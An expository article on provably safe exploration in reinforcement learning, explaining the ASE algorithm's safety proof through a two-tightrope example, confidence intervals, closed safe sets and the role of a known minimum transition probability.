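# Proofs of safety for goal-following policies in safe reinforcement learning

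## Learning in a world where some mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harm. Weaker versions of this requirement apply only after the agent has finished learning, while stricter ones apply from the first step of learning.

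Most learning algorithms that come with proofs are hard to reconcile with the stricter demand, because they try every kind of behaviour and rely on making up the losses later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. That assumption fails for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

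One way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to separate planning from acting. The agent plans as if the unexplored parts of the world were as good as possible, but it follows the plan only once it can show that the plan never leads to harm. A leading example is Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) proves that, with high probability, ASE stays safe throughout training in an unknown and random world.

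### States, actions and value

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A state-action pair is a state together with one action available in it, and ASE assesses safety pair by pair.

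Roderick and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions. Their agent knows the reward function R but not the transition function T. They justify the assumption that R is known by arguing that engineers usually write the reward function themselves. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a negative reward marks harm.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value from a state s is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy forever, with later rewards counting for less:

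V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

If no reward exceeds 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 that ceiling is 20.

### The two ropes

The ASE paper opens with the story of Philippe Petit, who in 1974 walked a tightrope between two buildings, each a thousand feet tall. Anyone planning such a walk would want to practise first on a similar wire a few feet off the ground. The following example, adapted from that story, has nine states and three actions.

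| State | Walk | Back | Hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | low rope 1 | stay | high rope 1 |
| Low rope 1 | low rope 2 | home | low platform, or fall to the mat |
| Low rope 2 | low platform | low rope 1 | low platform, or fall to the mat |
| Low platform | stay | low rope 2 | stay |
| High rope 1 | high rope 2 | home | goal platform, or fatal fall |
| High rope 2 | goal platform | high rope 1 | goal platform, or fatal fall |
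| Goal platform | stay | high rope 2 | stay |
| Mat | home | home | stay |
| Fatal fall | stay | stay | stay |

Every move succeeds with probability 0.7. If a walk, a step back, or a hop at home fails, the agent stays where it is. If a hop on a rope fails, the agent falls. A hop covers two places, except that a hop from the second place on a rope ends on the platform because the rope has no further place. The reward is 1 for every action on the goal platform, −1 for every action after a fatal fall, and 0 for everything else.

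An agent that knew all these probabilities would hop from home onto the high rope and then walk. The goal platform is worth 20. Each move that may need repeating multiplies the value by 0.7γ/(1 − 0.3γ), or about 0.93, so the plan is worth 17.3 from high rope 1 and 16.1 from home. Hopping from high rope 1 is faster but is worth only 0.95 × (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20) = 7.6.

### Exploration by optimism

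The agent does not know these probabilities, so it must decide when to try something new and when to rely on what has worked so far. A popular approach, called optimism, is to treat anything unfamiliar as excellent until the data show otherwise.

R-Max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced in *R-max*, does this most directly. Its agent starts with a model in which every action in every state gives the maximal reward. Once the agent has tried an action in a state a fixed number of times, it marks that state-action pair as known and replaces the optimistic assumption with the observed frequencies. It always follows the best policy for its current model. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such a policy either earns nearly the best possible reward or has a good chance of soon reaching an unknown pair. Since the number of unknown pairs is finite, the periods of poor reward must eventually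 end.

Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) is more graded. For each pair the agent keeps a confidence interval: a set of transition probabilities, centred on the observed frequencies, that contains the true ones with high probability and shrinks as observations accumulate. It then plans with the most favourable probabilities inside the interval. When the rewards are known, its estimate of the worth of action a in state s satisfies

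Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max over T′ in the interval of Σ T′(s′) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the number of steps on which MBIE acts badly is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Roderick and colleagues built ASE on MBIE because it keeps to states that might lie on the way to the goal, which wastes less effort than exploring the whole state space, as R-Max does.

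### Why optimistic agents fall into traps

Suppose an MBIE agent on high rope 1 has walked the rope often enough to estimate accurately that walking is worth about 17.3, but has never hopped there. The most favourable guess about hopping is that it always reaches the goal platform, which would make it worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the agent hops. The agent's information includes the penalty for a fatal fall, which is 1 per step forever, but nothing in its data connects hopping with falling.

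R-Max does no better. If it required ten tries before marking an action as known, the agent would have to hop from high rope 1 ten times to learn about that hop, and it would survive all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

A fatal fall is an extreme case of a trap, a state from which the agent can no longer avoid harm or recover its prospects. Efficiency proofs for optimistic agents usually assume that there are no traps. This assumption, called ergodicity, means that from any state, some policy eventually leads to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that researchers present it as a harmless technicality although most physical systems violate it. For example, a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after crashing. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state in which one wrong action leads to a state of very low value,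 and acknowledge that no learner without prior knowledge can be expected to choose correctly there. They say that their results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other.

Other proofs allow traps but stop counting mistakes soon after the agent falls into one. Strehl and Littman count a mistake at each step where the agent's policy is noticeably worse than the best policy *from its current state*. After a fatal fall, every action gives a reward of −1, so all policies are equally good and the agent makes no further mistakes. An agent that dies early can therefore score very well by this measure. Strehl and Littman chose it because early mistakes are inevitable in an unknown environment and discounting makes it impossible to recover the lost reward, so an agent can't reasonably be expected to achieve near-optimal return from the starting state.

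An algorithm that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot guarantee that it will both avoid disaster and earn high reward. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Trying an unknown action risks permanent low reward, and avoiding it risks missing the high reward. A better exploration rule does not help, because the agent's data does not contain the information it needs. A proof of safety therefore has to assume some information from outside. In the two-rope world, this information could be that everything on and around the low rope is harmless and that the two ropes behave alike.

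Agents without such precautions also enter unsafe states in small experiments. Roderick and colleagues ran plain MBIE, R-Max and ε-greedy (an agent that mostly follows its current best guess and sometimes acts at random) in two simulated worlds. In a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous states, MBIE entered 85 unsafe states on average, R-Max 5,016 and ε-greedy 915. In a simple platform game, the counts were 83, 542 and 768. These agents had the same information as ASE about which situations resemble each other, but they had no rule against acting before establishing safety. ASE and the other agents that followed such a rule entered no unsafe states in either world.

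### Delayed danger

Since the ASE agent is given the rewards, it can identify from the start which pairs are harmful in themselves. Avoiding those pairs is not enough, because an action can have zero reward and still leave the agent with only harmful choices afterwards. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker who has just lost balance, when nothing bad has happened yet but a fall is already inevitable. In the two-rope world, the hop on the high rope has a reward of 0, but every action available at the next step has a negative reward.

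The delay can be longer. Suppose a wind gave every action on the high rope a 1% chance of a fatal fall. Stepping on to the rope and each step along it would still give a reward of 0, but an agent on the rope would have no way off without risk. The decisive error would be the hop at home, even though the hop itself cannot cause a fall. To judge an action, the agent must therefore ask where each possible outcome leads, whether a harmless action is available there, where that action's outcomes lead, and so on. The answers depend on the transition function, which the agent does not know.

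### Three meanings of "safe"

Authors may mean quite different things when they call an agent safe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. For ASE, the important distinction is whether the guarantee applies to the whole trajectory, to each step, or to the average cost.

ASE gives the first kind of guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a harmful action, however long it runs. If δ is 0.01, the chance that it ever takes one is at most 1%.

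A per-step guarantee limits only the chance of harm at each step. Suppose an agent stays on the high rope, mostly walking but hopping about once in 300 steps, with a 0.3 chance of falling at each hop. Its risk averages about 0.3/300 = 0.001 per step on the rope, but its chance of having fallen is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, after a thousand such steps, and more than 99.99% after ten thousand. Roderick and colleagues warn that a per-step guarantee like this makes a dangerous action certain in the long run. This is true if the risk stays above some fixed positive number. If the risk shrinks fast enough that the total over all steps is at most δ, the guarantee for the whole trajectory still holds.

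The third meaning, a limit on expected cost, underlies a large family of methods. If the same agent incurs a cost of 1 when it falls, and costs are discounted by 0.95 per step, its expected discounted cost is 0.001/(1 − 0.95 × 0.999), just under 0.02. So an agent that is certain to die can satisfy a cost limit of 0.02, because its fall usually comes so late that discounting reduces the cost to almost nothing. Without discounting, the agent would exceed the limit, since its expected number of falls is 1. Wachi and colleagues give the general rule that the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits, provided that visits are not discounted.

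Apart from the problem with discounting, an average doesn't show how much damage varies between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. The best policy under an expected-damage limit c goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. If c = 5, this probability is 5/6, so one episode in six has no damage and about 16%, or (5/6)¹⁰, have ten units or more. If damage must instead be at most five units with probability 1, the best policy incurs exactly five in every episode.

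Safety guarantees also differ in when they hold. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after convergence, which typically include methods built on expected cost. Recent work has narrowed this gap but not closed it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can limit a robot's chance of any collision during an episode and, with high probability, keep violations of that limit small throughout training. But the limit applies to each episode separately, so at a permitted risk of 5%, the probability of at least one collision in a hundred episodes would be 99.4%. That is tolerable for robots that train in simulation, as these do, but it would not be for Petit.

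Whether it makes sense to call a single action safe also depends on the definition of safety. Moldovan and Abbeel, who accept a small chance of disaster, argue that it does not make sense, because the same state-action pair can occur in both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent uses it. Each hop on the high rope carries a 30% risk, so a standard that tolerated a 30% risk would pass an agent that hopped once but fail one that hopped twice, since its chance of surviving would drop to 49%. ASE's standard is stricter and in this respect simpler. A pair is safe only if every possible outcome, however improbable, leaves the agent a safe action to take next, so even one hop on the high rope is unsafe.

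## When the agent may follow its goal policy, and why that is safe

An ASE agent's goal policy is its optimistic plan. The agent follows this policy only once every state-action pair the policy might visit is in the certified set, which contains the pairs the agent has so far shown to be safe.

The proof relies on closed sets of state-action pairs. A set is closed if every possible outcome of every pair in it leaves the agent an action that is also in the set. A closed set is safe if it contains no harmful pair. An agent that starts in a safe set and takes only actions from it can continue forever without doing harm.

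### The guarantee and its assumptions

Roderick and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ASE meets two demands. It never takes a harmful action, and it performs noticeably worse than the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. As rewards are negative exactly where there is harm, the safety half is

P[ R(s_t, a_t) ≥ 0 for every t = 0, 1, 2, … ] ≥ 1 − δ.

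The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. **Initial safe set.** The agent starts inside a set of pairs that it knows to be safe, and it can get from any state there to any other without leaving the set.
2. **Connected safe region.** The agent could also travel freely within the set of all returnable pairs, those from which some harmless policy leads back to the initial safe set with probability 1.
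3. **Reasonable travel times.** Wherever such free travel is possible, some policy completes the trip within a polynomial number of steps with probability at least 1/2.
4. **Minimum transition probability.** The agent knows a number τ > 0 such that every possible outcome of an action has at least that probability.
5. **Familiar ways back.** From any returnable pair at the edge of a safe set that the agent has established, some safe route leads back along which every new pair closely resembles one inside the set.

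The agent also knows the rewards and has a list of analogies. An analogy is prior knowledge that two state-action pairs behave alike, with a bound Δ on how much their outcome probabilities can differ.

The proof of safety uses only the assumptions about the initial safe set, the minimum transition probability, the rewards and the analogies. The other assumptions are used to show that the agent eventually performs well. If they are false, the agent may practise forever without reaching its goal, but it will still be safe.

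### Three policies and one rule

The agent maintains three policies. It computes each of them optimistically, as MBIE does, but with different rewards.

| Policy | Purpose | Rewards used in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Earn reward | The true rewards, but −∞ for pairs marked as unsafe |
| Exploring | Gather data that could enlarge the certified set | 1 for pairs worth practising, 0 for other certified pairs, −∞ for all the rest |
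| Switching | Bring the agent to where its plan applies | 1 for pairs in the goal set, 0 for other certified pairs, −∞ for all the rest |

At the start, the pairs marked as unsafe are those with negative rewards. The agent later adds pairs that it cannot show to be safe.

The goal set contains every pair that the goal policy could visit from the initial state under the optimistic model. The policy may run forever, but the agent can compute this set by looking only |S| steps ahead, where |S| is the number of states, because the shortest route to any state never repeats a state.

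At each step the agent chooses a policy as follows:

- If the whole goal set lies inside the certified set and the current state is in the goal set, it follows the goal policy.
- If any part of the goal set lies outside the certified set, it follows the exploring policy.
- Otherwise, it follows the switching policy.

A state is in a set of state-action pairs if the set contains that state paired with at least one action. The agent uses the switching policy if it was practising off its planned route when it certified the last missing pair.

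New data can change the certified set, the plan and the goal set, so the agent recomputes all three. In their experiments, Roderick and colleagues did this only every 100 steps to save time. The delay does not endanger the agent, because an out-of-date certified set is still closed, just smaller than it could be.

The rule is stricter than safety requires. An agent that checked only its next action against the certified set would be just as safe, but it could loop forever. Suppose that in the two-rope world the agent has practised stepping on to the low rope and back off it, but not walking along it. By analogy, it has certified hopping from home on to the high rope and stepping back down, but not walking along the high rope. Under the weaker rule it would hop up, find that the next action in its plan is uncertified, and step back home on its way to practise. At home the next planned action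 would be certified again, so it would hop up again. Under ASE's rule it keeps practising until the certified set covers the whole plan.

A similar rule appears in earlier work on deterministic worlds, where each action has only one outcome. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, which adds safety to an existing learning algorithm. The existing algorithm suggests a decision, and GoOSE carries it out if it is already known to be safe. If not, GoOSE takes measurements at safe decisions until it can either approve the suggestion or rule it out and request another. In a random world, by contrast, a plan can branch at every step, so ASE has to check a set of state-action pairs.

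### Why all the confidence intervals can hold at once

ASE keeps the same kind of confidence intervals as MBIE. After n tries of a pair, the interval contains every probability distribution whose total difference from the observed frequencies, summed over all next states, is at most

w(n) = √( 2[ln(2^|S| − 2) − ln δ_T] / n ).

Each confidence interval contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ_T. The intervals are admissible if they all contain the true values. The rest of the safety proof assumes admissibility, so Roderick and colleagues first have to limit the chance that any interval is ever wrong.

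They use a union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This would be useless for an agent that computed a new interval after every step forever, with the same chance of error each time, because the sum would be infinite. ASE avoids the problem by ignoring data. Once it has tried a pair m times, it disregards all further results for that pair. It therefore computes at most m intervals for each of the |S||A| pairs, where |A| is the number of actions, and sets δ_T = δ/(2|S||A|m). The chance that any interval is ever wrong is at most

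|S||A|m × δ/(2|S||A|m) = δ/2.

The two-rope world has 9 × 3 = 27 pairs. With m = 2,000 and δ = 0.01, the agent computes at most 54,000 intervals. Each has about a one in 11 million chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 0.005.

The risk comes from computing intervals, and the agent computes only finitely many. After the last update, it keeps using the same intervals. Since the transition probabilities do not change, any interval that was right stays right, so further steps add no risk, however many the agent takes.

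A stricter safety level requires relatively few additional tries. In the two-rope world, the smallest outcome probability is τ = 0.3, and the agent can be sure of every possible outcome of an action once the width w(n) falls below half of that, 0.15. With the numbers above, this takes 1,994 tries. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, increases the number of tries only to about 2,400 (with m raised to 2,500 to allow that many), because the formula uses the logarithm of δ.

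The cap m on data comes from Strehl and Littman's analysis of MBIE. They introduced it mainly to make the proof work, and found in experiments that MBIE did better when m was very large or infinite. Safety does not require the cap, because one could instead give the nth interval of each pair an error probability proportional to 1/n², since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum. Safety also does not depend on choosing m well. If m is too small, the intervals never become narrow enough for the certified set to grow, and the agent stays safely where it started.

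The formula for w(n) assumes independent samples, and Strehl and Littman warn that the agent's samples may not be independent. For example, an agent that has hopped ten times on the high rope must have landed the first nine times, since a fall would have ended the series. They show that the bound holds anyway. To see why, imagine that someone lists the results of each pair's first m tries in advance, and the agent reads the next entry on a pair's list each time it tries that pair. The agent can hold a wrong interval after n tries of a pair only if the first n entries on that pair's list are misleading. The chance of that is at most δ_T, whether or not the agent ever makes n tries.

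Analogies do not add to the risk. When the agent transfers an interval from one pair to a similar one, it widens the interval by Δ, so the new interval is correct whenever the old one was. Roderick and colleagues therefore use only δ/2 of the permitted failure probability for safety and keep the other half for the bound on the number of poorly performing steps.

### Why every action comes from the certified set

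If all the intervals are admissible, the certified set is a safe set at all times. It begins as the initial safe set, and the agent adds new pairs only when it knows all their possible outcomes and the enlarged set is still closed. The agent never removes a pair, so an update cannot leave it in a state without a certified action.

Roderick and colleagues then prove by induction that the agent always chooses a certified action. The initial state belongs to the initial safe set. If every action so far came from the certified set, the agent has done no harm, and because the set is closed, at least one action in the current state is certified. They must also show that the agent picks such an action under each of the three policies.

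The exploring and switching policies take only certified actions because of their rewards. An uncertified state-action pair has reward −∞, and no later reward can make up for that, so its value is −∞. A certified pair has a reward of 0 or 1, and every state it can lead to has another certified action, so its value is at least 0. This also holds in the optimistic model, because certified actions keep the agent inside the certified set under every model it still considers possible. The best action is therefore always certified.

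A moderate penalty may not keep the agent from trying uncertified actions. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, uncertified pairs carry a penalty of 10, and the exploring policy can collect a reward of 1 per step once it reaches its target. In the optimistic model, an untried action may lead straight to the target, which would give that action a value of −10 + 0.95 × 20 = 9. A safe route of 16 steps would have a value of only 0.95¹⁶ × 20 = 8.8, so the agent would take the risk. Any penalty above 19 would prevent this in the example, while −∞ works for every discount factor.

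The goal policy has no such restriction. Its rewards must allow it to pass through uncertified pairs, because otherwise the agent would never find out which pairs are worth certifying. Safety comes instead from the rule for choosing policies. The agent follows the goal policy only in a state that is in the goal set, and the rule requires the whole goal set to lie inside the certified set. The action the agent takes in such a state is also in the goal set, so it is certified, which completes the induction.

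### What happens when the optimistic model is wrong

The agent works out its goal set from an optimistic model, which is usually wrong. The model's errors can't make a dangerous plan look safe, because the agent uses the model only to decide which pairs to check. Whether those pairs are safe depends on the certified set, which is closed under the true transition probabilities.

Suppose the high rope did not exist and the reward was on the low platform. All the pairs would be in the initial safe set, but the agent would not yet know where its actions lead. Under the most favourable model, a single walk would take it from home to the platform. The goal set would contain only that walk and an action on the platform, both certified, so the agent would follow its goal policy from the first step. If the walk succeeded, the agent would arrive on low rope 1, which the model did not predict and which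 is not in the goal set. But low rope 1 has certified actions. The agent would record the unexpected result, update its model and use the switching policy to return to the goal set.

In general, an unforeseen outcome can take the agent out of the goal set but not out of the certified set. Unforeseen outcomes can happen only with pairs from the initial safe set, which the agent may use before it knows what they do. For pairs it certified later, the agent knows every possible outcome and can misjudge only their probabilities. For example, after 2,000 tries at a walk with a success rate of 70%, the estimate in the optimistic model may still be 77%. The agent then expects to reach the platform sooner than it will, but it is not in danger.

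### Why the agent needs somewhere safe to start

The induction needs a first certified action, which the agent cannot obtain from experience. A fatal version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem shows how large the risk is without one. The agent can go left, which is fatal in world A, or right, which is fatal in world B.

Before its first step the agent has the same information in both worlds, so it must go left with the same probability p in both. It dies with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 1/2 in both worlds. If there were ten actions and only one was harmless, the lowest risk of death an algorithm could guarantee would be 90%.

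If the agent also has a third action, waiting, which it knows to be harmless, then it has an initial safe set with a single pair and can survive by waiting forever. But it learns nothing about left or right by waiting, so it can never go further. It also needs a reason to think that something it can safely try resembles something it can't. Turchetta and colleagues make both points about their own setting. Without decisions known to be safe, their algorithm might fail at the first step, and without some regularity in the world it could not assess whether a decision is safe before trying it.

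Plaut and colleagues divide the other ways to get past the first step into those that assume the agent can recover from any error (for instance, because someone resets it regularly), those that assume it has prior knowledge of the dangers, and those that assume it can ask for help. ASE relies on prior knowledge, but on less of it than methods in which the agent knows from the start exactly which actions lead to catastrophe.

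The initial safe set can still be large. In Roderick and colleagues' grid of islands, it covered the 7 × 7 island on which the agent started, except for the corners, and included all actions certain to keep the agent on the island. Moves in that world slip to one side 60% of the time, so any move from a corner could take the agent off the island, and no action there qualifies. In the platform game, the set similarly covered the whole first island. Someone has to supply the initial set, and if it is not closed, the induction fails at its first step.

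### The two ropes before and after practice

In the two-rope world, a natural initial safe set contains 14 of the 27 pairs, namely every action on the low rope, the low platform and the mat, plus walking and stepping back at home. The agent also knows that each action on the high rope resembles the same action on the low rope, with the goal platform in place of the low platform and a fatal fall in place of the mat. It knows too that hopping at home, which leads to the high rope, resembles walking at home, which leads to the low rope. All these analogies are exact, so Δ = 0.

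A run might go as follows.

| Stage | Current state | Goal set | Inside the certified set? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Home | Hop at home; stay on the goal platform | No | Exploring |
| Early practice | Low rope 1 | Hop at home; hop on high rope 1; stay on the goal platform | No | Exploring |
| Last missing pair certified | Low rope 2 | Hop at home; walk on high ropes 1 and 2; stay on the goal platform | Yes | Switching |
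| Return | Home | The same | Yes | Goal |

At the start the agent has never hopped at home, so in its optimistic model the hop leads straight to the goal platform. That would be worth 19, compared with 16.1 for the best safe plan in the real world. The agent has not certified the hop, so it instead practises the corresponding action, walking at home.

After enough practice, the agent knows that hopping at home either takes it to the high rope or leaves it where it is. Its plan might then continue with a hop along the high rope, which still always succeeds under the optimistic model. The agent therefore practises hopping on the low rope, where about three hops in ten end on the mat. After about 125 practice hops, the interval excludes every model in which hopping never fails. By analogy, a hop on the high rope has some chance of a fatal fall in every remaining model. Since every action after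 a fatal fall counts as −∞ in the plan, the hop does too, and the agent plans to walk instead.

To certify the final plan, the agent must also know that it could return from every point in the plan. This requires trying each of seven actions 1,994 times: walking at home, walking and stepping back at each of the two places on the low rope, and staying and stepping back at the low platform. Together these tries take about 14,000 steps, which is a lot for a rope with only two places.

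When the last of these pairs becomes certified, the agent may be on low rope 2. The certified set now covers its whole plan, but the plan does not pass through low rope 2, so the switching policy takes the agent back home. There it follows its goal policy for the first time, hops onto the high rope and walks across.

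## Finding out every outcome an action can have

The support of an action is the set of next states it can lead to with nonzero probability. Before an ASE agent certifies a state-action pair, it has to determine that pair's support exactly, because one overlooked outcome can lead out of the certified set.

### Why good estimates are not enough

A model that is accurate enough for most purposes in reinforcement learning may not be accurate enough for safety. As with the agent that hopped only occasionally on the high rope, a 0.001 risk of death per step hardly changes the discounted total reward but makes death certain in the long run. An agent whose model put this risk at zero would predict its reward almost correctly but wrongly expect to survive.

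*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes this difference in terms of robustness. An objective is robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model is also nearly the best in the real world. Discounted reward is robust, but safety is not. The paper's counterexample is a world in which the best policy is certain to stay safe. If the transition probabilities change even slightly, every policy that is best for the altered world is certain to fail in the original one.

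A proof based on closed sets avoids part of this problem, because whether a set is closed depends only on which outcomes each action can have. The agent must know which outcomes are possible, but it doesn't need their exact probabilities. The same sets are closed whether the chance of falling off the low rope is 0.3 or 0.4, but some of them may no longer be closed if the chance of a fatal fall is 0.001 instead of 0.

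### Where the interval's width comes from

ASE gets the zeros right with the confidence intervals it already keeps for planning, whose width after n tries is

w(n) = √( 2[ln(2^|S| − 2) − ln δ_T] / n ).

The formula comes from bounding the chance that the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by more than w in total. When they do, the frequencies are too high by more than w/2 for some group of next states, because overestimates and underestimates each make up half of the total. For any given group, this has probability at most e^(−nw²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its expected value. There are 2^|S| − 2 groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states, so by the union bound, the chance that at least one group is this far off is at most (2^|S| − 2)e^(−nw²/2). Setting this equal to δ_T, the permitted chance of error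 for one interval, and solving for w gives the formula.

### When the observed outcomes are the only ones

Lemma 2 of Roderick and colleagues assumes that all the intervals are admissible and that the agent knows the minimum transition probability τ, meaning that every outcome that can happen has probability at least τ. If the width for a pair is below τ/2, then the outcomes with an observed frequency above zero are exactly the outcomes that can happen.

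For a pair that the agent has tried itself, the proof takes two steps:

1. An impossible outcome never happens, so its observed frequency is zero.
2. A possible outcome has probability at least τ. The observed frequency is less than τ/2 away from that, so it is above τ/2 and the agent has seen the outcome at least once.

The lemma also covers pairs that the agent has never tried but knows by analogy. Suppose the agent has practised walking from home on to the low rope but has never tried hopping from home on to the high rope. It copies the observed frequencies from the practised pair to the untried one, matching each outcome with its counterpart, and widens the interval by Δ as before, to w(n) + Δ. If this sum is below τ/2, then w(n) and Δ are each below τ/2.

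1. If an outcome is impossible for the untried pair, its counterpart has a probability of at most Δ, which is less than τ/2. No probability lies between 0 and τ, so the counterpart is impossible too. The agent has never seen it and copies a frequency of zero.
2. If an outcome is possible for the untried pair, its probability is at least τ, so its counterpart has a probability above τ/2. Again no probability lies between 0 and τ, so the counterpart's probability is at least τ. The observed frequency is then above τ/2, and the agent copies a number above zero.

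Both directions rely on the assumption that no probability lies strictly between 0 and τ. Without it, a counterpart could have a probability such as τ/10, and the agent could neither rule it out nor count on having seen it.

### How many tries this takes on the two ropes

The following numbers apply the formula to the two-rope world, which has nine states and three actions. They do not come from Roderick and colleagues. As in the earlier practice run, τ is 0.3 and the width must fall below 0.15, but the permitted risk δ is 0.05 instead of 0.01.

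With an exact analogy and a cap of m = 1,900 tries per pair, δ_T is 0.05/(2 × 27 × 1,900), or about one in two million. The required number of tries is

n > 2(ln 510 + 14.53)/0.15² = 41.54/0.0225 = 1,846.1,

so the agent needs 1,847.

Suppose the ropes are only roughly alike, with Δ = τ/4 = 0.075. A walk that succeeds 70% of the time on the low rope might succeed only 66.25% of the time on the high one. Allowing for this difference uses half of the permitted width, which halves the room for sampling error and so quadruples the number of tries. The cap must also rise to 8,000, which adds a few more tries, so the agent needs 7,896 in total.

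These are large numbers for a simple question. If the agent only wanted to have seen every outcome at least once, far fewer tries would do. There are 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 conceivable transitions. Each one that is possible has a probability of at least 0.3, so it stays unseen in n tries with probability at most 0.7ⁿ. After 24 tries of every pair, the chance that any possible transition is still unseen is at most 243 × 0.7²⁴, which is less than 0.05. (ASE spends only half of δ on safety, and at that stricter level the answer is 26.)

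The simpler test also works with imperfect analogies. If Δ is smaller than τ, any outcome that is possible for one pair is also possible for its counterpart, since otherwise the outcome's two probabilities would differ by at least τ. Seeing every outcome of the practised pair is therefore enough to know the support of the other, and the additional tries at Δ = τ/4 do not improve safety.

The gap between the two tests widens if the agent knows only a very cautious value of τ.

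| Test | Tries per pair if τ = 0.3 | Tries per pair if τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Width below τ/2, exact analogy | 1,847 | about 260 million |
| Width below τ/2, Δ = τ/4 | 7,896 | about 1.1 billion |
| Every outcome seen, with probability 0.95 | 24 | 8,485 |

The width test needs a number of tries that grows with 1/τ², while the number for the simpler test grows only with 1/τ.

Part of the excess comes from the threshold of τ/2, which is stricter than necessary. If the agent has missed an outcome of probability τ, its estimates for the other outcomes must be too high by τ in total, so the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities is at least 2τ. For a pair that the agent has tried itself, a width below 2τ = 0.6 would therefore rule out a missed outcome, and reaching that width takes 116 tries. ASE uses a looser threshold when planning, dropping an unseen outcome from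 its models once the width is below τ.

The longer practice gives the agent better estimates of the probabilities. After 1,847 tries, the agent knows the success rate of a walk to within 7.5 percentage points. After 24 tries, the interval's width is still 1.3, and the largest possible difference between two distributions is 2, so the interval excludes very little. The agent needs narrow intervals anyway to plan well, and the part of the theorem about good performance requires narrower ones than safety does. Using the same intervals for both purposes keeps the proof simple. But an engineer who cared mainly about safety and wanted to limit practice would do better to count outcomes separately.

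### Why the agent must know τ

A world with finitely many states and actions always has a smallest non-zero transition probability. The agent is assumed to know a positive lower bound on it.

Suppose an action has a fatal outcome with probability 0.001. If the agent practises a harmless counterpart of the action 1,000 times, it will fail to see the corresponding outcome with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. It needs 2,995 tries to bring this probability below 5%. But if the outcome's true probability is 0.0001, the agent will still miss it 74% of the time with 2,995 tries. For any number of tries n, the agent will miss an outcome that has probability 0.05/n about 95% of the time.

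After n tries without a fall, the agent can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a fall is at most about 3/n. If it knows τ, then once 3/n is smaller than τ it can conclude with the same confidence that a fall is impossible, because any outcome that can happen has a probability of at least τ.

Setting τ too low is safe but slow, as the table shows, while setting it too high is dangerous. If τ is set to 0.3 but walking carries a 0.001 risk of falling, the agent has a 16% chance of finishing its 1,847 practice walks without a fall and then certifying the same walk on the high rope. The permitted failure probability of 5% does not cover this error, because the guarantee holds only if the assumption about τ is true.

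An agent that doesn't know τ can stay safe by never leaving its initial safe set, but it needs to know τ to go anywhere new.

### What no learner can do without it

Two papers from 2021 show that, for a large class of goals, no algorithm can meet a standard called PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") without τ. To meet this standard, an algorithm must, with high probability, find a nearly best policy after a number of samples or mistakes that depends on the size of the problem and the accuracy required, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

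Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm meets this standard for goals of the form "always stay safe". Their construction amounts to two possible worlds, each with two rooms. The agent starts in the first room, and at each step it can stay or move permanently to the second. In world 1, the first room is safe, but the floor of the second collapses with some small probability p at each step. In world 2, the floors are swapped. The best policy in either world survives with certainty. But a policy that is nearly the best in world 1 must have a probability close to 1 of staying in the first room forever, and such a policy almost certainly dies in world 2, so no policy is nearly the best in both.

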